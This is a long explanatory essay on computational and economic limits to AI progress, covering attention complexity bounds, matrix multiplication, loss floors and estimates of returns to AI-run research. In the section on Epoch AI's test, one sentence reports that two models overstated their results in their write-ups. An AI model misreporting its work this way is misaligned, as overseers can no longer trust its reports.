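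Two documents with no key words in common have a similarity of 0, the lowest possible. Finding the least similar pair therefore shows whether any two documents share no key words. This question is the orthogonal vectors problem, and the obvious way to solve it is to compare every pair. Finding a pair whose similarity is within a constant factor of the lowest is no easier, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

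The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no method for finding two documents with no key words in common is much faster than comparing every pair. More precisely, for every ε > 0, there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in O(n^(2−ε)) steps for n documents and c log n key words. If the conjecture is true, a model that takes only n^1.9 steps must fail at this task on large enough inputs, whatever its design or training.

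Alman and Yu also proved that a single unit of attention, with a small network before and after it, can do the task. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 documents, and that the weight between two documents starts at 1 and is divided by a billion for each key word they share. A blank entry has a fixed weight of 1/100,000. If a document shares a key word with every document in the set, their weights total at most a millionth, so the blank entry gets more than 90% of the attention. If it shares no key word with some document, that document has a weight of 1 and the blank entry gets less than 0.001%.

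### Small scores make attention easier

The example depends on large scores, because dividing a weight by a billion takes a difference in scores of about 21. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed that how hard attention is to compute depends on the size of the numbers. They considered queries and keys with on the order of log n entries each. If the entries grow more slowly than √log n, an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in almost linear time. If they can be as large as a constant times √log n, no algorithm can do so in n^(2−ε) steps, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH).

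With the usual scaling, entries of that size give scores of about log n. For one token to get most of the attention among n tokens, its weight must be about n times the typical one, so its score must be higher by ln n, or about 14 for a million tokens. If scores are much smaller, no token can get most of the attention, and the result is closer to a plain average.

The fast algorithm replaces the exponential with a polynomial. In the simplest case, each query and key is a single number, and 1 + s stands in for exp(s). Then

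Σⱼ (1 + qᵢkⱼ) vⱼ = Σⱼ vⱼ + qᵢ Σⱼ kⱼvⱼ.

The two sums on the right are the same for every token, so the program computes them once, and each token then takes a couple of operations. The better approximation 1 + s + s²/2 gives 1.63 for a score of 0.5, where the true value is 1.65. For a score of 10 it gives 61 instead of 22,026, so large scores need a polynomial of higher degree. With 128 numbers per query, a common size, a polynomial of degree 4 has about 12 million terms. Comparing every pair would take less computation unless the text had more than roughly 12 million tokens.

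*Poly-attention* (2026) applies the same method to a form of attention that scores tokens in groups of three. *Multi-Layer Transformers Gradient Can be Approximated in Almost Linear Time* (2024) gives a similar result for the gradients, which determine how to adjust the parameters during training.

### After the disproof of SETH

Both lower bounds relied on SETH, which turned out to be false in October 2026. Alman and Song started from a proof that, under SETH, finding a nearly closest pair among n points takes about n² steps. Alman and Yu likewise used SETH to show that comparing documents is hard. The reductions from these problems to attention are still valid, but SETH no longer supports the claim that the problems themselves are hard.

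The orthogonal vectors conjecture can replace SETH as the assumption behind these bounds. SETH implies the conjecture but not the reverse, so the conjecture can be true even though SETH is false. It directly implies the bounds for finding the least similar pair and for attention with large scores. Alman and Song's bound also follows, because Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams proved in 2019 that a substantially faster algorithm for finding a nearly closest pair would give one for orthogonal vectors, and vice versa.

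Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique*, reports that the conjecture is still open and that the best known algorithm takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, which approaches n² as the number of key words grows. He also proves that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need almost n² gates to solve the problem once the lists are somewhat longer than c log n. This bound doesn't depend on any hypothesis, but it is weak evidence about ordinary programs, because such circuits also need an enormous number of gates to tell whether a list contains an odd number of 1s, which a program can do by counting.

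The conjecture has less support than it used to. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) disproved a hypothesis that had implied a version of the conjecture for longer lists of key words. Fischer credits the result almost entirely to AI. The surviving version of SETH, which allows clauses of any length, also supports quadratic time only for longer lists. Brunner and colleagues point out that no suitable sparsification lemma exists for such formulas, so nobody knows how to get from this version of SETH to lists as short as c log n.

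Several similar hypotheses were refuted in the same few weeks. One was that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, takes about n² steps. The new algorithm takes O(n^1.9992). For a million numbers that is 1% fewer steps, before counting a constant factor that could easily cancel the gain. An equally small improvement for orthogonal vectors would refute the conjecture without changing how much computation attention needs in practice. An algorithm that took n²/1,000 steps would be very useful but would still be consistent with the conjecture.

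### Cheaper kinds of attention

Developers can avoid the quadratic growth in computation if they accept a different form of attention. With sparse attention, as in the Longformer model, each token might need only 4,000 comparisons, so a million-token text needs four billion comparisons instead of a trillion. Linear attention, as in Performer, uses a function that separates in the same way as the polynomial above, so the model can keep running totals instead of returning to every earlier token.

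State-space models such as Mamba also carry forward a summary of fixed size. A model with 10 megabytes of memory therefore can't reproduce 20 megabytes of random text after reading it once, and this limit doesn't depend on any conjecture.

Alman and Yu note that the faster methods usually lose some accuracy or bring gains that don't seem to carry over to large inputs. Ordinary Transformers have limits too. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), a survey of the alternatives, describes tasks that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't do in one pass on inputs of unlimited length. But if the Transformer first writes out T steps of reasoning, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can.

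A model whose attention takes less compute than standard attention can get around the document bound in a similar way, because the bound applies to total work. The model could write out enough intermediate steps, or run an ordinary program that compares every pair. Nobody has shown that models often need to search for unlike or matching pairs within a single pass over a very long text, which is the case where the bound would matter most.

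### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

A layer of a neural network multiplies a matrix of inputs, with one row per token, by a matrix of parameters. The textbook method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, since each of the four entries in the answer is a sum of two products. Strassen found in 1969 that seven are enough. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), his method computes

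- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
- p₃ = a(f − h)
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + b)h
- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ and p₃ + p₅. The bottom row is p₂ + p₄ and p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆. For example, p₃ + p₅ is af − ah + ah + bh, which simplifies to af + bh, the correct top-right entry.

The letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix, and the program can multiply those blocks by the same method. Doubling the size then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the number of steps grows as n^2.81 instead of n³.

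Lowering the exponent further took decades. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) reports that Strassen reached 2.48 in 1986 with a new technique called the laser method. By 1990 the record was about 2.376, and by early 2026 it had fallen only to 2.371177. One improvement in between, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, lowered it from 2.37287 to 2.37286. In October 2026 OpenAI reached 2.258 and soon afterwards 9/4, or 2.25. In November OpenAI settled the exponent at 9/4 with a matching lower bound.

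The November paper also contained a result that outside researchers noticed only later. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), the paper proves that a Boolean circuit that checks a list for repeated entries must grow faster than the list. Earlier bounds for such circuits, including the record of 3.1n gates, grew only in proportion to the input. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir thinks the circuit result may be more important than the matrix result.

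### How the exponent reached 9/4

OpenAI's original proof for the exponent of 9/4 didn't construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) supplied one by developing a trick from OpenAI's paper. The trick gets several products out of fewer multiplications. Using longer numbers makes this easy but saves nothing. For example, multiplying 7 by 3,005 gives 21,035, which contains both 7 × 3 = 21 and 7 × 5 = 35, but 3,005 has twice as many digits as 3 and 5 together.

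The new trick uses polynomials, which behave like numbers without carrying, and makes each input only one place longer. To multiply A by P₁, P₂ and so on up to P_(c+1), the algorithm instead multiplies it by the c combinations

P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, …, P_c − zP_(c+1),

where z shifts a polynomial by one place. It shifts the results by different amounts and adds them. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves AP₁ at one end and AP_(c+1) at the other, and the remaining products follow one by one. The gap between the two ends has room for part of one more product, so c multiplications yield c + 2 results.

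Pass repeats this in many variables and then turns the savings into a method for matrices. His formula gives exponents just above

1.5 × ln(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/c).

This is 2.367 for c = 10, already below the record from earlier in 2026, and 2.261 for c = 100. It approaches 2.25 as c grows. Pass calls the algorithm galactic. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives another proof, which extends the bound from complex numbers to every number system with the usual four operations.

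### Why AI developers don't use these methods

Some improvements do apply to small matrices. Using Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. Kasanmascheff recounts that in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly revise programs, found a method for complex numbers that needs 48. Applying it recursively six times would multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with 12.2 billion multiplications, 12% fewer than Strassen's 13.8 billion.

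But multiplications no longer take most of the time. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the textbook method would take 0.14 milliseconds for matrices of this size. One round of Strassen's method saves an eighth of that, or 0.017 milliseconds. But it also adds or subtracts blocks 18 times, and each time the chip moves about 25 megabytes of data. At 3.35 terabytes a second, these 18 steps take 0.135 milliseconds, eight times as long as the time saved.

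The saving grows as n³ and the data movement as n², so under these assumptions Strassen's method would be faster only for matrices with more than about 32,000 rows. Careful code can lower that threshold by combining some of the additions with the multiplications. Strassen's method also tends to increase rounding errors, which is a problem because AI developers already use numbers with few digits.

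The lower bound of 9/4 matters even less for AI. It applies to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, but a network can tolerate small errors, and its developers choose the matrices. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, skips most of the multiplication for any given token.

Checking a matrix product can take far fewer steps if a small chance of error is allowed. To check whether AB = C for n × n matrices, a program can multiply both sides by a random list of 0s and 1s, which takes about n² steps and catches a mistake at least half the time. Without randomness, the number of steps needed for checking grows with the same exponent as for multiplying, according to *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic* (2026).

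### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Even unlimited computation can't make text fully predictable, because many different words could follow a phrase like "she ordered a". In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the unavoidable part of the loss is the constant 1.69, which is equivalent on average to choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens.

With the 2023 training budget and the best balance of model size and data, the same formula gives a loss of about 2.12. If the constant is right, nothing could reduce that loss by more than 20%. But the constant is an estimate from fitting a curve to models whose losses were well above it. The MIT scaling experiments gave an estimate of 1.9 for their own text and tokeniser. The constant also depends on how much preceding text the model is given, since earlier chapters of a novel make the next word easier to predict.

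A lower bound on a model's loss doesn't by itself limit what the model can learn to do. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard calculation, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to almost 0. Its average loss falls by only 0.005, but it has learned to do the calculations. Models can also learn from sources other than text. A chess program that learns by playing against itself can beat every amateur, even though nobody can perfectly predict amateurs' moves.

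### How fast error can fall with more data

Statistics provides lower bounds that hold for every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. To estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, we can toss it D times and use the fraction that land heads. The typical error is proportional to 1/√D, so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many tosses. No other method can do better in general, because the tosses don't contain enough information.

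Learning a function can take far more examples when it has many inputs. In 1982 Charles Stone proved how quickly the error can fall when all we know about the function is that it is smooth. If its slope is limited and it has d inputs, the best achievable worst-case squared error with D examples shrinks as D^(−2/(2+d)). Halving that error takes 2.8 times as many examples for one input, 64 times as many for ten and 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many for a hundred.

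Programs can learn to recognise objects in pictures with thousands of pixels, although this formula implies that they could not. Real pictures must therefore be far more regular than arbitrary smooth functions. The formula is correct but covers functions that developers never encounter. For text, the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has a data exponent of 0.28, so halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes about 12 times as much text. This trend was measured for one kind of model, and better methods might improve it.

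A learner that chooses its own examples can also avoid many statistical bounds. Suppose a machine fails above an unknown temperature between 0 and 1 on some scale. Finding that temperature to within a millionth takes on the order of a million random tests, but only 20 if each test is at the middle of the remaining range.

### The human brain as a reference point

People learn language from far fewer words than current models do. A child has heard or read roughly 100 million words by the early teens, a few thousand times fewer than the 370 billion tokens in the balanced 2023 budget. Children also see, touch and act, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it suggests that today's training methods are far from the limit.

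Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the organisation describes as a rough research note, uses the brain to estimate how much more efficient training could become:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. A common way to get this number is to assume that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years.
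2. If the jump in training computation from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matched the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations. (OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6.)
3. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, its training would be 10²⁹/10²⁴, or 100,000 times, less efficient than human learning.
4. The brain isn't the limit either. Davidson and Houlden estimate that better data and better algorithms could add another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.
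5. Multiplying these gives 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of about 10¹².

At the often-quoted rate of 3× a year, a trillion-fold gain would take 25 years, and the low end of the estimate would take 19. If the estimate is roughly right, a forecast that extends the trend for ten years doesn't reach a physical limit.

Every step is uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power gives a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the first step could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The second step was a guess about a future model. If training compute grew 4× a year from 10²⁵ operations in 2024, it would not reach 10²⁹ until about 2031. If a model trained with 10²⁷ operations were as capable as a person, the gap in the third step would be only 1,000-fold. AI models have recently solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve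 for decades, so in some fields the gap may already be smaller than the note's estimate.

The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes of information, so whatever evolution passed on is compact, and developers would only have to find an equivalent once, rather than repeat hundreds of millions of years of evolution in every training run. But the calculation doesn't estimate how hard it would be to find.

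The extra factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ is the weakest part of Forethought's estimate. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but nothing is known to learn thousands of times more efficiently than a person. Forethought gives sensible reasons to expect such gains, but they don't imply a particular number: people spend little of their lives in focused study, some learn much faster than others, and brains have to work within biological constraints. Better data may also take a lot of computation to produce, which would be missed by counting only the final training run.

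Forethought's note bases its hardware limit on Landauer's principle, a physical law that limits ordinary computers to about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. At ten erasures per operation, that allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly three million times what chips achieve today. Software has no comparable law. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best, but nobody knows how to calculate how good it is. Forethought adds that progress could slow long before it reaches such a limit, for example because of regulation or diminishing returns.

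## Diminishing returns to research on algorithms

Progress in algorithms may slow long before software reaches any physical or mathematical limit, because each gain can take more research than the last. For pretraining methods, Barnett found that the computation behind each discovery grew about 2.5-fold a year. Developers have kept up by hiring more people and buying more chips. If AI takes over the research, more efficient software will also add researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

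### The growth equation

Economists usually model this with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is the efficiency of the software and I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, then

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β),

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four times as many people make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team improves the software at half the percentage rate once its efficiency has doubled.

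The returns parameter is r = λ/β. If research input grows steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Suppose λ is 1 and a field has used 1,000 researcher-years so far. If r is 1, doubling its efficiency takes another 1,000 researcher-years, and the next doubling takes 2,000. If r is 0.5, the same two doublings take 3,000 and 12,000 researcher-years.

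While people do the research, efficiency can grow at a steady rate for any positive r if the number of researchers keeps growing exponentially. The growth rate of efficiency is then r times that of research input.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that those chips can run, so I is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which increases with A if r is above 1 and decreases if r is below 1. Here are two cases with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months:

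| Doubling of efficiency | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 24 |
| Third | 6.0 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 96 |

In both cases, the workforce doubles each time efficiency doubles. With r = 2, the next doubling of efficiency needs only 1.4 times as much work as the last, so it takes less time. With r = 0.5, it needs four times as much work, so it takes longer.

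The times in the middle column never add up to more than 41 months. Efficiency would be infinite by then, so the equation must stop holding earlier. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that returns worsen as software approaches its limits, so that progress eventually slows again.

### Estimates for chess, solvers and machine learning

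Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for several kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted improvements in its rating into equivalent amounts of computation, counting about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try out changes. For 2013 to 2024, they found λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% interval is roughly 0.53 to 1.12, so r could be above or below 1.

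Most estimates of r for AI use a shortcut, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For Stockfish this gives 55% / 23%, or 2.4, nearly three times the more careful estimate. The shortcut works only if both rates are steady, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate of progress. They measured research input by the number of authors who published on the subject.

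| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Satisfiability (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

With so little data, the results depend heavily on the starting assumptions, which already put the median r at 1. The highest estimate, for SAT, has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time instead of measuring it. They combined Moore's law with Fichte and colleagues' conclusion that software had contributed at least as much as hardware.

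The linear programming estimate is based on the ninefold speedup over twenty years that Koch and colleagues measured. Bixby's average speedup of 3,300-fold between 1988 and 2004 means a doubling about every 1.4 years. If the number of researchers grew at the same rate in both periods, the shortcut would give an r more than four times as high for the earlier period. A field's r can therefore change over time, so forecasters can't measure it once and extrapolate.

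These estimates are still well above the figure of about 0.25 that Erdil and colleagues get for the US economy as a whole. Even there, the data don't show with statistical confidence that the number of researchers affected productivity at all, because both grew so steadily that it is hard to separate cause from coincidence.

### Whether researchers can do without more experiments

AI researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and a larger workforce would have to share the same chips. The model of AI-run research leaves this out because it assumes that progress comes from thinking alone. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster machines let researchers explore more complex ideas. If so, software would improve more slowly without better hardware.

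How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra researchers can make up for a lack of computation. Suppose a laboratory has one unit each of researchers and computation, and both are equally important. If σ is 2, a hundred times as many researchers raise research output 30-fold, and ten thousand times as many raise it 2,550-fold. If σ is 0.5, the same increases raise output only 1.98-fold and 1.9998-fold, and no number of researchers can more than double it.

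Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, which measures how easily computation and researchers can replace each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A strong response to the price change suggests a high σ. Their first calculation gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so by this estimate a shortage of chips would not stop a large AI workforce from making progress.

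The second calculation assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though computation got cheaper. Under this assumption, the same data give σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. If σ is below 1, runaway progress is possible only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition implausible, because human researchers could then have set off runaway progress by themselves.

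There is little reason to trust either number. The data set has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation. They assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments each company could run, which is a serious problem for the second calculation. The assumed ratio may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

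Other evidence is mixed. About half of the innovations that Barnett examined required fairly little computation, but small experiments might miss the scale-dependent improvements that produced most of the gain in the MIT study. A direct test would randomly assign different amounts of staff and computation to research teams, but this would be expensive.

### The case for rapid acceleration

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI progress could accelerate sharply even on a fixed stock of chips. Their argument has four main steps:

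1. Soon after AI can do all AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones.
2. The efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, which is probably faster than the growth in research input, so r is probably above 1.
3. Software progress also brings new abilities, which measures of efficiency leave out.
4. Shortages of computation and long training runs will slow progress, but developers can probably work around them.

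If r is below 1, progress eventually slows, but it could be extremely fast for a while first. Suppose that human researchers double efficiency in 12 months, that AI then raises research input 1,000-fold, and that the Stockfish values of λ and β apply. Progress at first becomes about 15 times faster (1,000^0.39). Because r is 0.83, each doubling takes 6% longer than the last, but the first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would still take less than eleven months in total. This calculation assumes that the AI researchers don't run short of experiments.

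The six-month doubling time in the second step is a compromise between eight months for training and about four months for the cost of running models. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the four-month figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Developers also make models cheaper to run by training small ones for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training computation saves roughly tenfold on each use. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not keep increasing training computation in this way.

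On the fourth step, Forethought argues that better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs. Whitfill and Wu reply that if experiments must stay close to the size of the largest models, better algorithms raise the effective computation of both equally, so the chips can still run only as many full-size experiments as before. Forethought's argument therefore requires small experiments that reliably predict what happens at full size. Training runs also take months, so developers would have to use some of the efficiency gains to shorten them instead of making better models.

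Dependence on scale is another obstacle. If the best new algorithms help only when training computation increases, as the Transformer did, gains from them will eventually stop if the stock of chips is fixed. But developers may have found mostly such methods because their budgets were growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers with a fixed budget would have looked for different methods.

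### Cheaper old abilities and new ones

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it means that some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead divides research into tasks. It defines efficiency as the amount of work a chip can do on tasks AI can already perform, and capability as the share of tasks AI can perform.

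For research to keep accelerating, AI has to become both more efficient and more capable. Suppose research consists of ten equal tasks that have to be done in fixed proportions, and AI can do nine of them. However efficient AI becomes, people still have to do the tenth, and even if they all work on it, research can speed up at most tenfold. If AI learns the tenth task but becomes no more efficient, the fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks with the same total amount of AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration continues only if the returns for efficiency and for capability both exceed 1.

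His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, just above that threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. This is the ratio of the logarithms of two growth rates, about 2.5-fold a year for efficiency and about 2.4-fold for staff at leading developers. Even if 1.07 is right, progress could accelerate only slowly. With λ = 1, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would shorten the doubling time only from 12 months to 7.6.

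The estimate for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. It uses a measure from the AI evaluation group METR: the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that AI completes half the time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. He estimates that each doubling automates 60% of the work that only people could do before. But that 60% comes from only 15 test tasks that took people over four hours, and including all tasks over one hour would reduce it to about 30%.

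When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, partly because the model leaves out computation for experiments. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, which suggests that making AI more efficient quickly enough may be harder than making it more capable.

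The efficiency result depends on what counts as research input. Tadepalli's baseline counts only staff at leading developers. Including their experiments raises the growth of research input and lowers the ratio from 1.07 to 0.80. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose number grew by only 23% a year, would raise it to more than 4. Ho and Whitfill estimate 1.89 for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), and Tadepalli's comparison gives a range of 1.07 to 3.21 for their estimate. Given this spread, it is not yet clear whether r for AI research is above or below 1.

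*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates how much AI improvements must raise research effort for progress to accelerate without more people or chips, while people still do much of the research. It uses Epoch AI's index of AI capability, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If r is 1, progress accelerates only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

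The actual figure appears to be about 9% per point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity from AI. That gain is probably an overestimate, so the true figure is probably lower. But 9% is an average for the whole period. If the entire gain had come with the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 17%, just above the threshold.

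### Efficiency gains that AI has found

Direct evidence of AI improving software ranges from small savings in code to new algorithms. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a new method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices and had recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity by improving how jobs are assigned to machines. AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication routine in the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. Whitfill and Wu give this result as an example of AI speeding up AI research.

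At 3× a year, training efficiency improves by 1% in about three days. Making the routine 23% faster removes about 19% of its running time, so if this saved 1% overall, the routine took only about 5% of training time. Eliminating it would have saved no more than that 5%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI research will have growth spurts for this reason. AI may improve some parts of the software very quickly, but the remaining parts then determine the overall speed.

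The factoring records of September 2026 involved a larger improvement. RSA numbers are products of two large primes, and factoring them tests the security of a widely used kind of encryption. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that the public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude on 19 September.

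By the usual formula for the number field sieve, the standard factoring method, an 896-bit number takes between six and seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Like most of Leiserson's gains in matrix multiplication, this mainly improved how well the code fits the hardware, and nothing in the account suggests that the method needed fewer steps. The work shows that AI agents can quickly do specialist engineering that people had left undone.

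Inventing a better training method was much harder for AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch AI asked models to match a recent human invention that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

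This is only one task, so it doesn't show that AI can't invent algorithms. In the same month, AI models found new algorithms for satisfiability and matrix multiplication that specialists had failed to find for decades. A computer can check a proof almost immediately, whereas testing a training method takes many experiments, and the results may not hold at a larger scale. AI may therefore improve code and prove theorems much faster than it improves its own training.

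### Forecasts of AI-run research

Forecasts have moved towards faster progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave a median of 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

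The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, went further in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

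Epoch AI's test is some evidence against such an early date, although newer models have already replaced the two that did worst. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That estimate is relevant to when AI could take over the research, but much less relevant to r.
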